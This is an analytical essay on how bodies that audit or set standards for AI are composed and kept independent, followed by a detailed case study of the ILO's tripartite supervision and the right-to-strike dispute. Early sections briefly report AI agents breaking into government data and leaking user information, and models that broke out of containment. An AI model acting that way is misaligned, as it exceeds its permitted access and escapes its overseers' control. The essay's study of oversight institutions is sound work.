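# Composition and independence of bodies that audit or set standards for AI systems

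## The bodies that audit or set standards for AI, and what independence means

An AI oversight body is an organisation that writes requirements for AI systems, checks whether those systems and the companies behind them comply, or acts on the findings. These bodies include government offices, private firms, charities and government-appointed panels of scientists. Nearly all are recent. The United Nations panel on AI first met in March 2026. In August 2026, the European Union began enforcing its AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots and coding agents. California passed a law on approving private AI auditors a month later.

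Before that, the companies largely checked themselves, and to a great extent they still do. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe a market in which the developer decides which outsiders do the testing, what they may test, who pays them and what the public learns. They link the recent demand for better checks to a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into government data and leaked users' information.

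An audit is a structured check of whether a system or company meets stated criteria. Someone other than the maker carries it out and reports a conclusion. An evaluation is narrower and consists of one or more tests of what an AI system can do or tends to do. A standard is the published set of requirements or methods that an auditor checks against. An audit may rely on evaluations, but a company whose model passes every evaluation could still fail an audit, for example because nobody there has the authority to stop a release.

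### Four jobs

Kalkar and colleagues use the example of an AI tutor for schools, built on another company's model. Someone has to write a standard that sets out which errors matter in a classroom, which tests count and how much uncertainty is tolerable. An auditor then has to check the tutor against that standard, in a stated version and for a stated use, because a finding about one version may not hold after the next update. Someone has to approve auditors who are fit for the work and withdraw approval from those who do it badly. The result also has to be enforced, by ordering a change, imposing a fine, refusing to buy the tutor or awarding damages.

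People confuse these jobs because the word "oversight" covers them all. Someone who reads that a testing firm "oversees" a company may think the firm has powers that only a regulator has.

Kalkar and colleagues propose a scheme in which standard-writers conduct no evaluations, auditors do not certify themselves, and the body that approves auditors does no auditing. Audit findings serve as evidence, and regulators, courts, insurers and buyers decide what follows from them. The separation is meant to avoid conflicts of interest. An organisation that both wrote and ran a test would have to admit its own mistake to report that the test was bad. An organisation that approved auditors while competing with them for work would have a reason to turn rivals away.

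Separating these jobs has drawbacks, though. Most of the bodies in the scheme do not yet exist, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge, and a small field may not have enough people to staff them all. Knowledge is also lost at each hand-off, since the official who decides on a fine did not see the test. The EU has combined two of the jobs in its AI Office, a department of the European Commission that can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). A law can also provide for one job but not a related one. California has a state agency approve auditors but does not require developers to hire one, while Illinois requires large developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028 but names no agency to approve the auditors.

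### Who does what in late 2026

Private committees write most technical standards. The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) jointly publish voluntary standards by consensus, including ISO/IEC 42006, which sets requirements for the organisations that audit and certify companies' AI management systems. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, draft standards to support the AI Act. These standards are also voluntary, but under Article 40 of the Act, a system that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers.

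The two scientific panels have different roles. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives governments a shared body of evidence. It released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few days before a UN meeting on AI governance in Geneva, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The EU's panel is much closer to enforcement. It alerts the AI Office to systemic risks and advises on evaluation methods, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Its members also contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had broken out of containment, according to the Commission's November 2026 announcement, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

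Britain and the United States each have a government office that tests the most capable AI models. The American office began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, the Associated Press found in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Neither office can order a company to do anything. In *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the news site Transformer still judges the British office more influential, describing it as feeding into regulation and working with the national cybersecurity agency.

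| Body | Job | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | None of the four; supplies evidence | Writes scientific assessments for member states |
| EU AI Office | Enforces; can also evaluate | Polices the makers of general-purpose models |
| EU AI Act Scientific Panel | Advises the enforcer | Warns of systemic risks and advises on evaluation methods |
| ISO/IEC committees | Write standards | Draft voluntary international standards |
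| CEN and CENELEC committees | Write standards | Draft European standards that support the AI Act |
| UK AI Security Institute | Evaluates | Tests frontier models for the British government |
| US CAISSI, formerly CAISI | Evaluates | Tests frontier models within the Commerce Department |
| State agencies in California and Connecticut | Approve auditors | Designate independent verification organisations (IVOs) under 2026 laws |
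| State-designated IVOs | Audit | Private or non-profit auditors that a state has approved, or soon will |
| METR | Evaluates | Non-profit that tests models in partnership with their developers |

Approval of auditors is the least developed of these functions. No US federal body approves AI auditors, although proposals in Congress would create one, and California's first designations are due by 2028. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls for an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the US body that inspects and disciplines the auditors of listed companies. The new body would be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

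### Independent from whom?

A claim that a body is independent is incomplete unless it says from whom. In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) distinguish between independence from industry and the older problem of independence from states, and object that the UN panel's documents settle neither. Such a claim should also address independence from the body's funders and from the evaluators' own profession.

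Most people take independence to mean distance from the company under audit. A company that assesses itself is usually called the first party, a reviewer under contract to it the second, and a more detached reviewer the third. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, finds that these labels blur in practice and proposes looking at control instead. The relevant questions are who decides which systems the inquiry covers, which questions it may ask, and whether the findings are made public, and also whether the reviewer hopes for a long relationship with the company or others like it.

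Her two examples come from hiring software. HireVue, which sells automated video interviews, hired the auditing firm ORCAA to examine its product. HireVue released the report only to readers who accepted a legal agreement, and the report did not disclose how much HireVue had influenced its wording. In the other case, academic researchers ran a "cooperative audit" with the hiring company pymetrics. Either audit could be called independent, though each tested a company's claims about bias on one product, using measures fixed in advance.

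Independence from government is a separate matter, and other kinds of independence do not guarantee it, as the American testing centre shows. Transformer reported that in June 2026 the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. In October The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would answer to White House officials, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press much the same a month later. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to suit the technology industry. Defenders expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money, and a White House official said the reason for the move was coordination problems with the Commerce Department. No altered finding has come to light, but outsiders have very little to compare because publication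 has stopped.

Funding is a third source of influence. The UN panel names its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gives no amounts, conditions or declarations of its members' interests. Tucker and colleagues note that this is not evidence of capture, in which a body serves the interests of those it should check. They argue that naming a donor does not show how the body manages the donor's influence. Small evaluation groups often get their funding from the company they audit. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* treats this dependence as the main weakness of the field.

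People most often forget that evaluators may also need independence from their own profession. Few people can test advanced models, and many of them know one another. Kalkar and colleagues, drawing on work from the Center for Democracy & Technology, warn of a "monoculture" in which evaluators and company staff share friends, employers and a view of which risks matter. Contracts would not reveal this. According to the contributor notes in *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others on California's AI safety law, one contributor has joined Anthropic since finishing work on the report, another OpenAI, and a third the California state office that handles emergencies. None of these moves is improper, and they are hard to avoid in such a small field. Kalkar and colleagues may be right to argue for more evaluation, covering everyday harms as well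 as catastrophes, but they work for evaluation organisations and also belong to a particular school of thought.

More independence from one group means less from another. A testing office that runs on public money has no obligations to AI companies, but its funding makes it depend heavily on a minister. A charity that refuses money from both companies and government will rely on its donors. No body is independent of everyone, so sensible designers ask which dependence would do the most damage to its particular job.

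### Rules, conduct and belief

Formal independence is the protection from outside influence that a body's rules provide, such as fixed terms or limits on removal. The regulation on the EU's Scientific Panel states that its experts should be independent of any AI provider and act "independently, impartially and objectively". Actual independence is how far a body in practice reaches conclusions that its appointers, funders or auditees dislike. Rules make such conclusions safer to reach, but they do not ensure that a body reaches them, and the actual independence of a body that has so far pleased everybody is untested. The EU panel is too new to judge. The questions it supplied about containment failures must have been unwelcome to the companies. However, the AI Office requests and pays for the panel's work, and the rule about providers does not cover that relationship.

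Independence, which concerns who can put pressure on a body, is also easy to confuse with impartiality, which concerns how the body weighs evidence. A campaign group may depend on no one and still have decided the answer before it starts, while a company's internal audit team may depend on the company for its wages and still report honestly. Kalkar and colleagues allow evaluators to have values and opinions about AI, but ask that these not settle the finding beforehand. They note that forensic science needed safeguards because expertise and good intentions did not protect examiners from bias.

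Independence does not make an auditor competent, meaning able to get the answer right. A wholly independent auditor with a bad test can reach the wrong conclusion without any outside pressure. Competence is a real constraint in this field. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) acknowledges that outside assessors still find it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what they intend.

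In the summer of 2026, the American testing centre had competence but lacked independence. Transformer credited it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, and reported that it was still testing models. But in April the White House had removed the centre's new director after four days in the job, and in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. Its tests seem to have had little influence on the government's decision to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

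Accountability means that a body must explain its work, let others check it and bear consequences when the work is poor. This limits independence, because a body is most independent when it answers to nobody. The two can be reconciled by holding the body accountable for the quality of its work but not for the conclusions it reaches. Kalkar and colleagues propose that the approving body sample finished audits, grade them as accepted, accepted with corrections or materially deficient, and pause new assignments for auditors whose work is repeatedly deficient. Auditors would then be accountable for sloppy evidence without having to reach a particular result. This separation is hard to maintain in practice, because a reviewer who dislikes a result can usually find something wrong with the method.

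Credibility is the degree to which outsiders have good reason to believe a body's findings, and do believe them. Either can exist without the other. A 2025 survey by Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, found that 67 percent of Americans had a positive impression of the idea before any state had passed a law to designate one. People can also doubt sound work, particularly when they had no part in choosing who did it. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026) that governments need assessments attuned to political realities while scientists need freedom from political influence. Appointment by governments may help the UN panel get the attention of governments that would ignore a panel of self-selected experts, but it also worries Tucker and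 colleagues.

### What distance costs

The more independent an auditor is of a developer, the less it knows about the developer's models and plans. Insiders can experiment on a model directly, talk frankly with colleagues and learn what the company plans to do next. Bogen observes that this access supports deeper testing, but it also comes with restrictions on what the tester may publish or demand. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that works with several leading developers, has cautioned that its evaluations do not amount to meaningful oversight, and Bogen places these evaluations towards the low end of her scale of independence.

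However, distance from a company can also reduce an auditor's independence, because an outsider without access has to take the company's word. Tucker and colleagues find this problem in the UN panel's report, which warns that developers conduct many of the safety assessments themselves but bases its own claims about AI capabilities largely on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The panel uses no tests that would let it do otherwise. To address this problem, Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance, which rise as the auditor sees more non-public information and relies less on the company's statements. The first level matches the best current practice, the second is their recommended near-term goal for the leading developers, and the fourth would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. Nobody can yet perform audits at the third and fourth levels.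 On this view, an auditor should have little financial or career connection to the company but extensive access to its information.

Developers can limit outside evaluators' access or stop working with them altogether, the Associated Press noted. This gives evaluators a reason to be tactful even if no one threatens them. Evaluators can reduce this pressure by depending less on developers. A member of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, says in a discussion under *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing official ties with developers would inconvenience the group but not threaten its survival. This independence is most useful for research that does not require a developer's help. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI instead moved toward closer ties, promising to place outside evaluators inside their companies with employee-like privileges. Kalkar and colleagues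 report that disputes over what these evaluators may publish have already begun.

Legal powers can also secure access, since a body that can compel disclosure does not need to stay on good terms with the companies it examines. On 29 August 2026 the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, some of which asked about independent external evaluations of models, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers fall short, the Office may evaluate the model itself, though its evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, as Stan reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). Kalkar and colleagues suggest a measure that needs fewer resources, letting auditors return "insufficient evidence" as a formal finding so that a company gains nothing by withholding documents.

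Keeping auditors at a distance from AI companies reduces their expertise as well as their access. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people who move between AI companies and audit work in either direction. These periods would loosen ties within the profession, but they would also temporarily keep some of the best-qualified people out of auditing.

How a body settles these trade-offs depends on features that outsiders can look up, or at least ask about. One is how it divides its seats between representatives of interest groups and experts. The International Labour Organization, the UN agency where governments, employers and workers jointly set labour standards, has a century of experience with this. Other features are who sits on a body's panels and committees, who chooses and pays its auditors, how long members serve, who can remove a member or withdraw an auditor's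 approval, what it publishes and what it keeps secret, and what it can compel. For AI, it also matters that the body is judging a technical system rather than a government or an employer.

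## How the International Labour Organization divides seats between interests and experts

The International Labour Organization (ILO) has seats for both interest groups and experts, and each depends on the other. Governments, employers and trade unions negotiate labour standards. A committee of lawyers who represent none of these groups examines how each country applies the standards, and delegates of the three groups then debate the most serious cases. The core of this system dates from 1926. It broke down in 2012, when employers refused to accept a right that the lawyers had read into a treaty. The dispute ended up before the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, which answered in May 2026.

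The ILO has 187 member states, according to the ICJ's 2026 advisory opinion *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*. It has adopted 192 conventions, which are treaties that bind the states that ratify them, and 209 recommendations, which are not binding.

### Who fills the seats

The International Labour Conference meets every June in Geneva and adopts the ILO's standards. Each member state sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate. Article 4 of the ILO Constitution gives each delegate a separate vote, so a worker delegate can vote against the government that paid their travel costs. A new convention needs two-thirds of the votes cast. If every delegate votes, governments cast half the votes and need support from employers or workers to pass a convention. Employers and workers cast a quarter each, so neither group can block a convention on its own.

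The Governing Body runs the organisation between Conferences. It has 56 regular members in the same proportions: 28 represent governments, 14 employers and 14 workers. It sets the Conference's agenda, appoints the experts and elects the Director-General, who heads the permanent staff.

A government names its country's employer and worker delegates, but Article 3 of the Constitution requires it to agree the names with the most representative organisations on each side. Which organisations qualify is not always obvious. In 1921 the Dutch government passed over the country's largest union federation and chose a delegate backed by several smaller federations that together had more members. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, approved the choice the next year. Today a committee of one government, one employer and one worker member hears objections to delegates,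 and the Conference can exclude a delegate by a two-thirds vote.

Elections to the Governing Body take place every three years, and each group votes separately. Ten of the 28 government seats go automatically to the states "of chief industrial importance", including the United States, China, Germany and India. The other governments elect the remaining 18. The employers' delegates elect the 14 employer members, and the workers' delegates elect the 14 worker members.

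Much of the real choosing happens inside two federations, the International Organisation of Employers (IOE) and the International Trade Union Confederation (ITUC), which coordinate the employers' and workers' groups. For example, before the election of a Director-General in November 2026, both federations announced on 30 October that they backed the incumbent, Gilbert Houngbo of Togo, according to ABC Color's *Yolanda Díaz defiende su candidatura a dirigir la OIT* (2026), and a Peruvian candidate withdrew within days. Together the two groups hold 28 of the 56 votes, so a candidate backed by both needs only one government for a majority. Europe's union confederation objected to the ITUC's decision, and for a while the workers' vote looked likely to split.

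Arab News' *Former Togo PM re-elected as UN labor agency chief* reported that Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, withdrew just before the vote and said that union leaders had denied much of the movement "the freedom to vote". Houngbo won re-election with 51 votes and five abstentions. Díaz had reason to complain because she had lost, and the ballot was secret, so worker members could have voted against their leaders' wishes. But a union that disagrees with the leaders of its group can take part only through that group.

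The ILO varies the shares with the task, as the table shows. Governments have half the votes where the organisation makes rules and spends money, and a third where it judges how governments behave. None of the three groups has a seat among the experts.

| Body | Who sits on it | Who chooses them | Task |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Labour Conference | Four delegates per state: two government, one employer, one worker | Each government, in agreement with the main employers' and workers' organisations | Adopts standards |
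| Governing Body | 28 government, 14 employer and 14 worker members | Each group at the Conference, apart from ten reserved government seats | Sets the agenda, appoints experts, elects the Director-General |
| Committee of Experts | 20 people in a personal capacity | The Governing Body | Gives a legal reading of each country's record |
| Conference Committee on the Application of Standards | Delegates of all three groups, with votes weighted equally | The groups | Debates selected cases |
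| Committee on Freedom of Association | 18 members, six from each group, with an outside chair | The Governing Body | Examines complaints about union rights |

### A government's report

When a country has ratified Convention 87, the 1948 treaty on freedom of association, its labour ministry must report to the ILO every three years on the relevant law and practice. Reports on conventions that the ILO considers less fundamental are due every six years. The ministry must send copies of its report to the main employers' and workers' organisations, which can send comments to the ILO. If the ministry describes union registration as free and simple, for example, the national union federation may send the ILO a list of refused applications.

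The reports and comments go to the Committee of Experts on the Application of Conventions and Recommendations. Its 20 members are judges, professors and labour lawyers. The Governing Body cannot instruct them, but it appoints them for renewable three-year terms, which gives the interest groups some influence over them. The experts meet in Geneva towards the end of each year and compare a country's law and practice with what the convention requires.

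The committee sends the government a "direct request" on technical points or when it lacks information, and publishes an "observation" when it finds a serious failure to meet the convention. Many of these exchanges are routine. The ICJ mentions, for example, that the experts asked Kiribati to amend its legislation on strikes, and that Kiribati told them in 2022 that it had done so.

The observations then go to the June Conference, where the Committee on the Application of Standards, made up of delegates from all three groups, selects about two dozen of them for debate. Spokespeople for the employers and the workers negotiate the list without the governments, whose conduct is at issue. A representative of each listed government answers to the committee for the country's record, delegates respond, and the committee adopts conclusions that the employers' and workers' spokespeople have drafted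 together. The committee's report goes to the full Conference for approval.

The order of these steps partly protects the experts' legal findings from politics. The tripartite committee chooses only from cases in which the experts have already published a finding, so employers and workers cannot invent a violation to embarrass a government. They can leave a case off the list, but the experts' observation stays in print, and anyone can compare the published findings with the cases that were debated. The experts cannot compel a debate. They also depend on organised interests for much of their information, and hear less from countries where unions are weak or forbidden.

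### A union's complaint

Some complaints about union rights, such as those over imprisoned union leaders, are too urgent to wait for the next report. In 1951 the Governing Body set up the Committee on Freedom of Association (CFA) to examine complaints about union rights. A national union, or an international federation to which it belongs, can submit a complaint in writing, with evidence. The state need not have ratified Convention 87, because the ILO treats freedom of association as a duty that comes with membership.

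ILO staff send the complaint to the government and ask for its response, and several rounds of letters may follow. The committee considers the file at one of its three meetings a year. Each of the Governing Body's three groups supplies six of the committee's 18 members, and the chair comes from outside all three. The members meet in private, which makes it easier for them to depart from their group's usual position but harder for outsiders to check whether anyone does. They try to reach every decision by consensus.

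The committee's published procedures bar nationals of the accused state, and anyone who holds office in the organisation that complained, from taking part in the case or being present. If the committee finds a violation, it makes recommendations to the Governing Body, which can approve them and ask the government to report on what it has done. The ILO has heavier procedures for grave cases.

All 18 members serve in an individual capacity, as the ICJ notes, which is an odd requirement for people who hold their seats because they are employers, trade unionists or officials. The exclusion rule covers formal ties to a case but not sympathy, and a union official from one country will often sympathise with one from another. The committee's balance restrains it, since trade unionists who want a finding and employers who want a complaint dismissed each have to persuade someone from the other group.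 The Committee of Experts instead relies on its members having no group to please.

### The quarrel over the right to strike

Article 3 of Convention 87 gives workers' and employers' organisations the right "to organise their administration and activities and to formulate their programmes", but the convention does not contain the word "strike". The system broke down over whether that right includes stopping work.

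The experts reached their answer over 33 years, during which nobody amended the convention. In 1959 they noted that a ban on strikes might conflict with it. In 1983 they called a general ban incompatible with the principles of freedom of association, and in 1992 they concluded that Article 3 includes recourse to strikes. The CFA had already asserted in 1952, in a case about Jamaica under British rule, that the right to strike was an essential part of trade union rights, but it did not tie the right to Convention 87 until 1977. Commissions of Inquiry, which the ILO appoints for the most serious complaints, adopted the same reading in five cases from 1971 on, including one about communist Poland in 1984.

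In 1989, employers began to object to the experts' comments on strikes. They argued that the experts had misread the convention and, more fundamentally, had no authority to interpret conventions. Workers defended both the reading and the experts' role. The two groups tolerated the disagreement until the 2012 Conference, when they had to negotiate the usual list of cases for the committee to examine. The employers called the experts' comments on strikes illegitimate and refused to discuss any case that involved them. The two groups could not agree on a list, so the committee examined no country, even on other subjects such as forced labour and child labour.

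The next year the employers asked the experts to state in their reports that their views were not binding and that the ILO's tripartite bodies had not approved them. The committee returned to work, but it has left the right to strike out of its conclusions on Convention 87 ever since. In 2015 employers and workers issued a joint statement that let supervision continue and left the legal question open. At the same meeting the government members sided with the workers, declaring that freedom of association could not be fully realised without protection of a right to strike.

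In July 2023 the workers' group asked for the question to go to the ICJ, and 36 governments supported the request. The ILO's *Action to be taken on the request of the Workers' group* (2023), the staff's paper for the meeting that followed, records that the employers tried to slow the process by having a screening group, on which all three interests sit, first decide whether the item could go on the agenda. The ILO's legal staff replied that nobody on the screening group could hold back a request that the Constitution provides for.

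A special meeting of the Governing Body must be held if any 16 members request it, or if 12 of the 14 employers or 12 of the 14 workers do. All 14 worker members signed a request, which was enough to force a meeting. The Governing Body had held only three special meetings before, the last in 1970, and the chair had called each one voluntarily. The employers then used the same rule to demand their own meeting, where they hoped to start work on a protocol to Convention 87 that would define the right to strike and its limits. One group can force a discussion this way but can't force a decision, since a majority of the full Governing Body takes 29 votes and the workers and employers have 14 each.

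On 10 November 2023 the Governing Body voted to ask the Court. The next day it decided not to put a new standard on strikes on the agenda of the 2024 Conference, according to the formal request to the Court (ILO, 2023). The workers' original proposal had included a second question, whether the Committee of Experts was competent to derive the right to strike from the convention and to specify its limits. The Governing Body dropped that question before the vote, so the Court was never directly asked about the experts' authority, which the employers had contested for over thirty years.

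### What each side argued, and what the Court decided

At the October 2025 hearings, the employers argued first from the convention's text and history. Roberto Suárez Santos of the IOE told the judges that the convention "neither explicitly nor implicitly covers the right to strike", according to The Standard's *Top UN court to rule on right to strike*. The employers added that national rules differ widely, for instance on whether emergency services may strike, and that an abstract right would not resolve those differences. They said they accepted the right to strike in national law but objected to finding it in this treaty.

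The underlying argument was about who makes ILO law. Employers, workers and governments negotiate each convention, and an obligation that none of them negotiated lacks the consent on which the system rests. In IOE's *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, the employers complained of "non-tripartite" guidance from the experts and said the ILO should define the right through negotiation. One participant went further and urged the Court to refuse the case, arguing that an answer would decide a dispute between employers and workers without their consent.

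The unions answered that a strike is plainly one of the activities a workers' organisation organises, and that ILO bodies had said so for decades. Harold Koh, who spoke for the ITUC, warned that if the Court disagreed, employers would challenge the right to strike one country at a time, beginning where courts are compliant and civil society is weak. Rita Yip, an employers' representative, called the unions' case "inflammatory and alarmist".

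The employers' position had a weakness, because in 2013 they had said that the experts could not interpret conventions since the Constitution gave that task to the ICJ, yet ten years later they opposed asking the ICJ. The two positions can be reconciled, because the employers wanted detailed rules for exercising the right, and a court would struggle to write those even though it can decide whether a right exists. Still, opposing both routes leaves only negotiation, where the employers have a veto.

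On 21 May 2026 the Court held by ten votes to four that Convention 87 protects the right to strike. It reasoned that strikes fall within the ordinary meaning of "activities" and that protecting them fits the treaty's purpose. It gave no view on the right's scope, limits or conditions. *Right to strike protected under key labour treaty, says UN World Court* (Mishra, 2026) reported two of the dissents. Judge Peter Tomka thought the majority had stretched the convention beyond what states agreed to, and Judge Xue Hanqin called the opinion human rights advocacy.

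Some participants had argued that the record of the convention's drafting deserved special weight because it captured a negotiation among the three groups. The Court disagreed and applied the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties. It also found the drafting record inconclusive, since the discussion in 1947 and 1948 had mostly concerned public officials. Employers and workers therefore have seats in drafting a convention but no special authority over how it is interpreted afterwards.

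The Court also said that it could give "great weight" to the views of the ILO's supervisory bodies while remaining free to disagree with them. It noted that they differ from the UN's expert committees on human rights treaties but thought they do a similar job. The judges were impressed that 20 independent lawyers, a committee of employers, unionists and officials, and several inquiries had all come to the same view. This agreement is somewhat less impressive than it looks, because these bodies read one another's work. In 1964, for example, the CFA endorsed the experts' opinion that an absolute ban on strikes could restrict what unions do. But the CFA includes employers and works by consensus, so its later findings could hardly have stood for decades if every employer on it had objected.

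The opinion is not binding, but it carries great authority in the 158 countries that have ratified the convention, according to the Los Angeles Times' *United Nations' top court says right to strike is protected* (2026). The Governing Body was due to discuss next steps at its November session. A legal commentary from July, Wolters Kluwer's *The right to strike under ILO Convention No. 87* (2026), calls the opinion a turning point but probably not the end of the matter. That seems right, because employers can no longer easily deny that the convention covers strikes, but they can still dispute every limit the experts propose and refuse to agree to a list of cases.

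### What seats for interests buy, and what they cost

The most obvious benefit of seating unions and employers is the information they bring. A labour ministry rarely reports its own failures, but a union has every reason to write to Geneva when the police break up its meeting, and an employers' federation will point out what the union's account omits. Both sides are biased, and the system works because their biases run in opposite directions. This protection fails where the two sides want the same thing. An employer and a union in a polluting factory may both prefer that nobody measure the river, so a body made up only of the two would judge the neighbours' complaint poorly.

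Acceptance is harder to measure. The employers' conduct is some evidence of it, since they disputed the experts' reading for 37 years but kept their seats and went on negotiating other standards. A group that has helped write a rule finds it harder to dismiss as foreign. But although the employers accepted what they had negotiated, they felt free to reject what experts later derived from it. Governments are less steady still, because their representatives bring the current government's opinion, which can change with an election. Britain withdrew its written statement to the Court in October 2024, three months after a change of government, and the United States withdrew its own in September 2025, eight months after one.

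Deadlock is the best-documented drawback. In 2012 a disagreement stopped the committee from examining any countries that year, because it needed a list of cases and both groups had to agree on it. The ILO background paper reports a widespread feeling that the dispute had damaged the credibility of the supervisory system. Article 37 of the Constitution had provided from the start for disputes about interpretation to go to the Court, but it took 11 years to assemble a majority willing to use it. A tripartite body that cannot refer a dispute to someone outside can rely only on its members' goodwill to resolve it.

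Giving seats to interest groups also invites bargaining over matters that should not be bargained over. Whether a country jails strikers is a matter of fact, but whether the case reaches the Conference floor depends on a negotiation in which each side may give up one case to get another. Outsiders cannot see these trades, so nobody can say how often they have kept out a serious case. The ILO limits the damage by leaving findings to the experts and bargaining only over how much attention they get. In the strike dispute, however, the employers tried to make the experts' interpretation itself depend on the groups' approval.

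Unregistered, self-employed and unemployed workers have no seats of their own at the ILO. The Infobae column *OIT* (2026) points out that in various regions unregistered and unemployed workers together far outnumber those in formal jobs, and proposes that the ILO give them and the self-employed formal representation. A street vendor has no employer to bargain with and usually no union. Employers' federations and unions may mean well by such people, but they answer to their own members, whose interests can differ. For example, unions may want labour inspectors to close an unregistered workshop even though its workers have no other way to earn a living. Adding seats would help, but someone would have to decide who speaks for the unemployed, and the Dutch case of 1921 suggests that this is hard even for union members.

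A committee of experts alone would have avoided the breakdown of 2012 and would probably have read Convention 87 the same way. But the employers had a reasonable complaint. Over several decades, 20 unelected experts had gone from treating a right as possible to treating it as established. The employers could contest this through their seats at the Conference. Without those seats, they would have had to go to national courts or urge governments to ignore the ILO. Giving interest groups seats lets them obstruct the work, but it also keeps their objections inside the organisation, where others can answer them.

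### The 2026 conclusions on AI in manufacturing

The ILO has applied its method to AI, in a modest form. From 13 to 17 April 2026 it held a technical meeting in Geneva on AI in manufacturing, a sector that employs almost 500 million people. The Governing Body had approved the meeting in November 2025. The idea came from IndustriALL, an international federation of industrial unions, according to its *ILO puts decent work at the centre of AI in manufacturing*. Officials, employers and trade unionists from 54 countries took part. On the last day they adopted what the ILO calls the first tripartite conclusions on the subject.

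Employers and workers each got something they wanted. Delegates agreed that governments should help enterprises to seize AI's productivity potential, a goal framed in employers' terms. They also agreed that workers must be informed, involved and consulted in good time before a company introduces an AI system likely to affect them. According to IndustriALL, the workers' group had wanted the meeting to treat AI as a matter of rights, safety, privacy and pay, not only of innovation and competitiveness. The adopted text covers these subjects, refers to wider social protection and labour inspection, and calls for the gains from AI to be broadly shared.

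Accounts of the meeting come mainly from those with a stake in its success. An ILO director, whose organization hosted the meeting, described productivity and workers' rights as shared goals that involve no trade-off. IndustriALL wrote its report for its members. The Cypriot employers' federation Oev reported mainly that it had joined a small delegation, according to Kiprinform's *Oev joins ILO technical committee on artificial intelligence in manufacturing* (2026). None of these accounts describes what the employers resisted or what either side gave up to get the text.

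The workers' group had union representatives from eight countries: Argentina, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Singapore, Sweden and the United States. They spoke for manufacturing workers everywhere, including the many who belong to no union. Neither the engineers who build the systems nor the people who buy the goods had a group of their own.

Agreement took five days here, while the right to strike has been disputed for decades. The subject was new, so nobody had a long-standing position to defend. More importantly, the conclusions are not binding. Employers could accept a sentence about consultation because no committee of experts will examine whether they followed it. Before an auditor could check a factory against the conclusions, someone would have to settle how long before installation a company must consult, what it must disclose about the system, and whether a software update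 counts as a new introduction. Employers and unions would probably disagree on those points.

Older conventions may do more in the meantime. The delegates reaffirmed that the ILO's fundamental rights, including freedom of association and safety at work, apply in full where companies use AI. A state that has ratified the ILO's main convention on occupational safety already has to report on how it protects workers. A union could tell the experts that an automated line is setting a dangerous pace, and the experts could then ask the government what its inspectors had done about it. They could not say much about the system itself, because they are lawyers and the procedure gives them documents to read but no means of testing software.

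The conclusions were due to go in November 2026 to the Governing Body, which only had to approve them for distribution. They also assign work to the ILO's staff, including better data on AI's effects, research, case studies of collective agreements and technical help for members. At the same session Houngbo, just re-elected, said that perhaps no challenge was more decisive than AI. Arab News reported that the staff who would do this work are facing job cuts because funding has fallen, particularly from the United States.

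## Who sits on AI panels, commissions and standards committees

The ILO gives its lawyers and its interest groups separate tasks, whereas bodies that judge AI mostly have either experts or representatives of interest groups. The UN and the EU have panels of hand-picked experts, and California nearly created a commission with seats for named interests. Technical standards come from open committees, which almost anyone can join through a national standards body. A panel reflects the judgement of whoever picked its experts, a commission depends on which groups the law names, and an open committee tends to reflect whoever can afford to keep attending.

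### Experts chosen by governments and by a regulator

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, drawn from more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies, the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, reviewed the candidates, according to Secretary-General António Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*. Guterres announced his 40 nominees on 4 February 2026. The General Assembly then appointed all of them for three-year terms that began on 12 February, as IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* reports.

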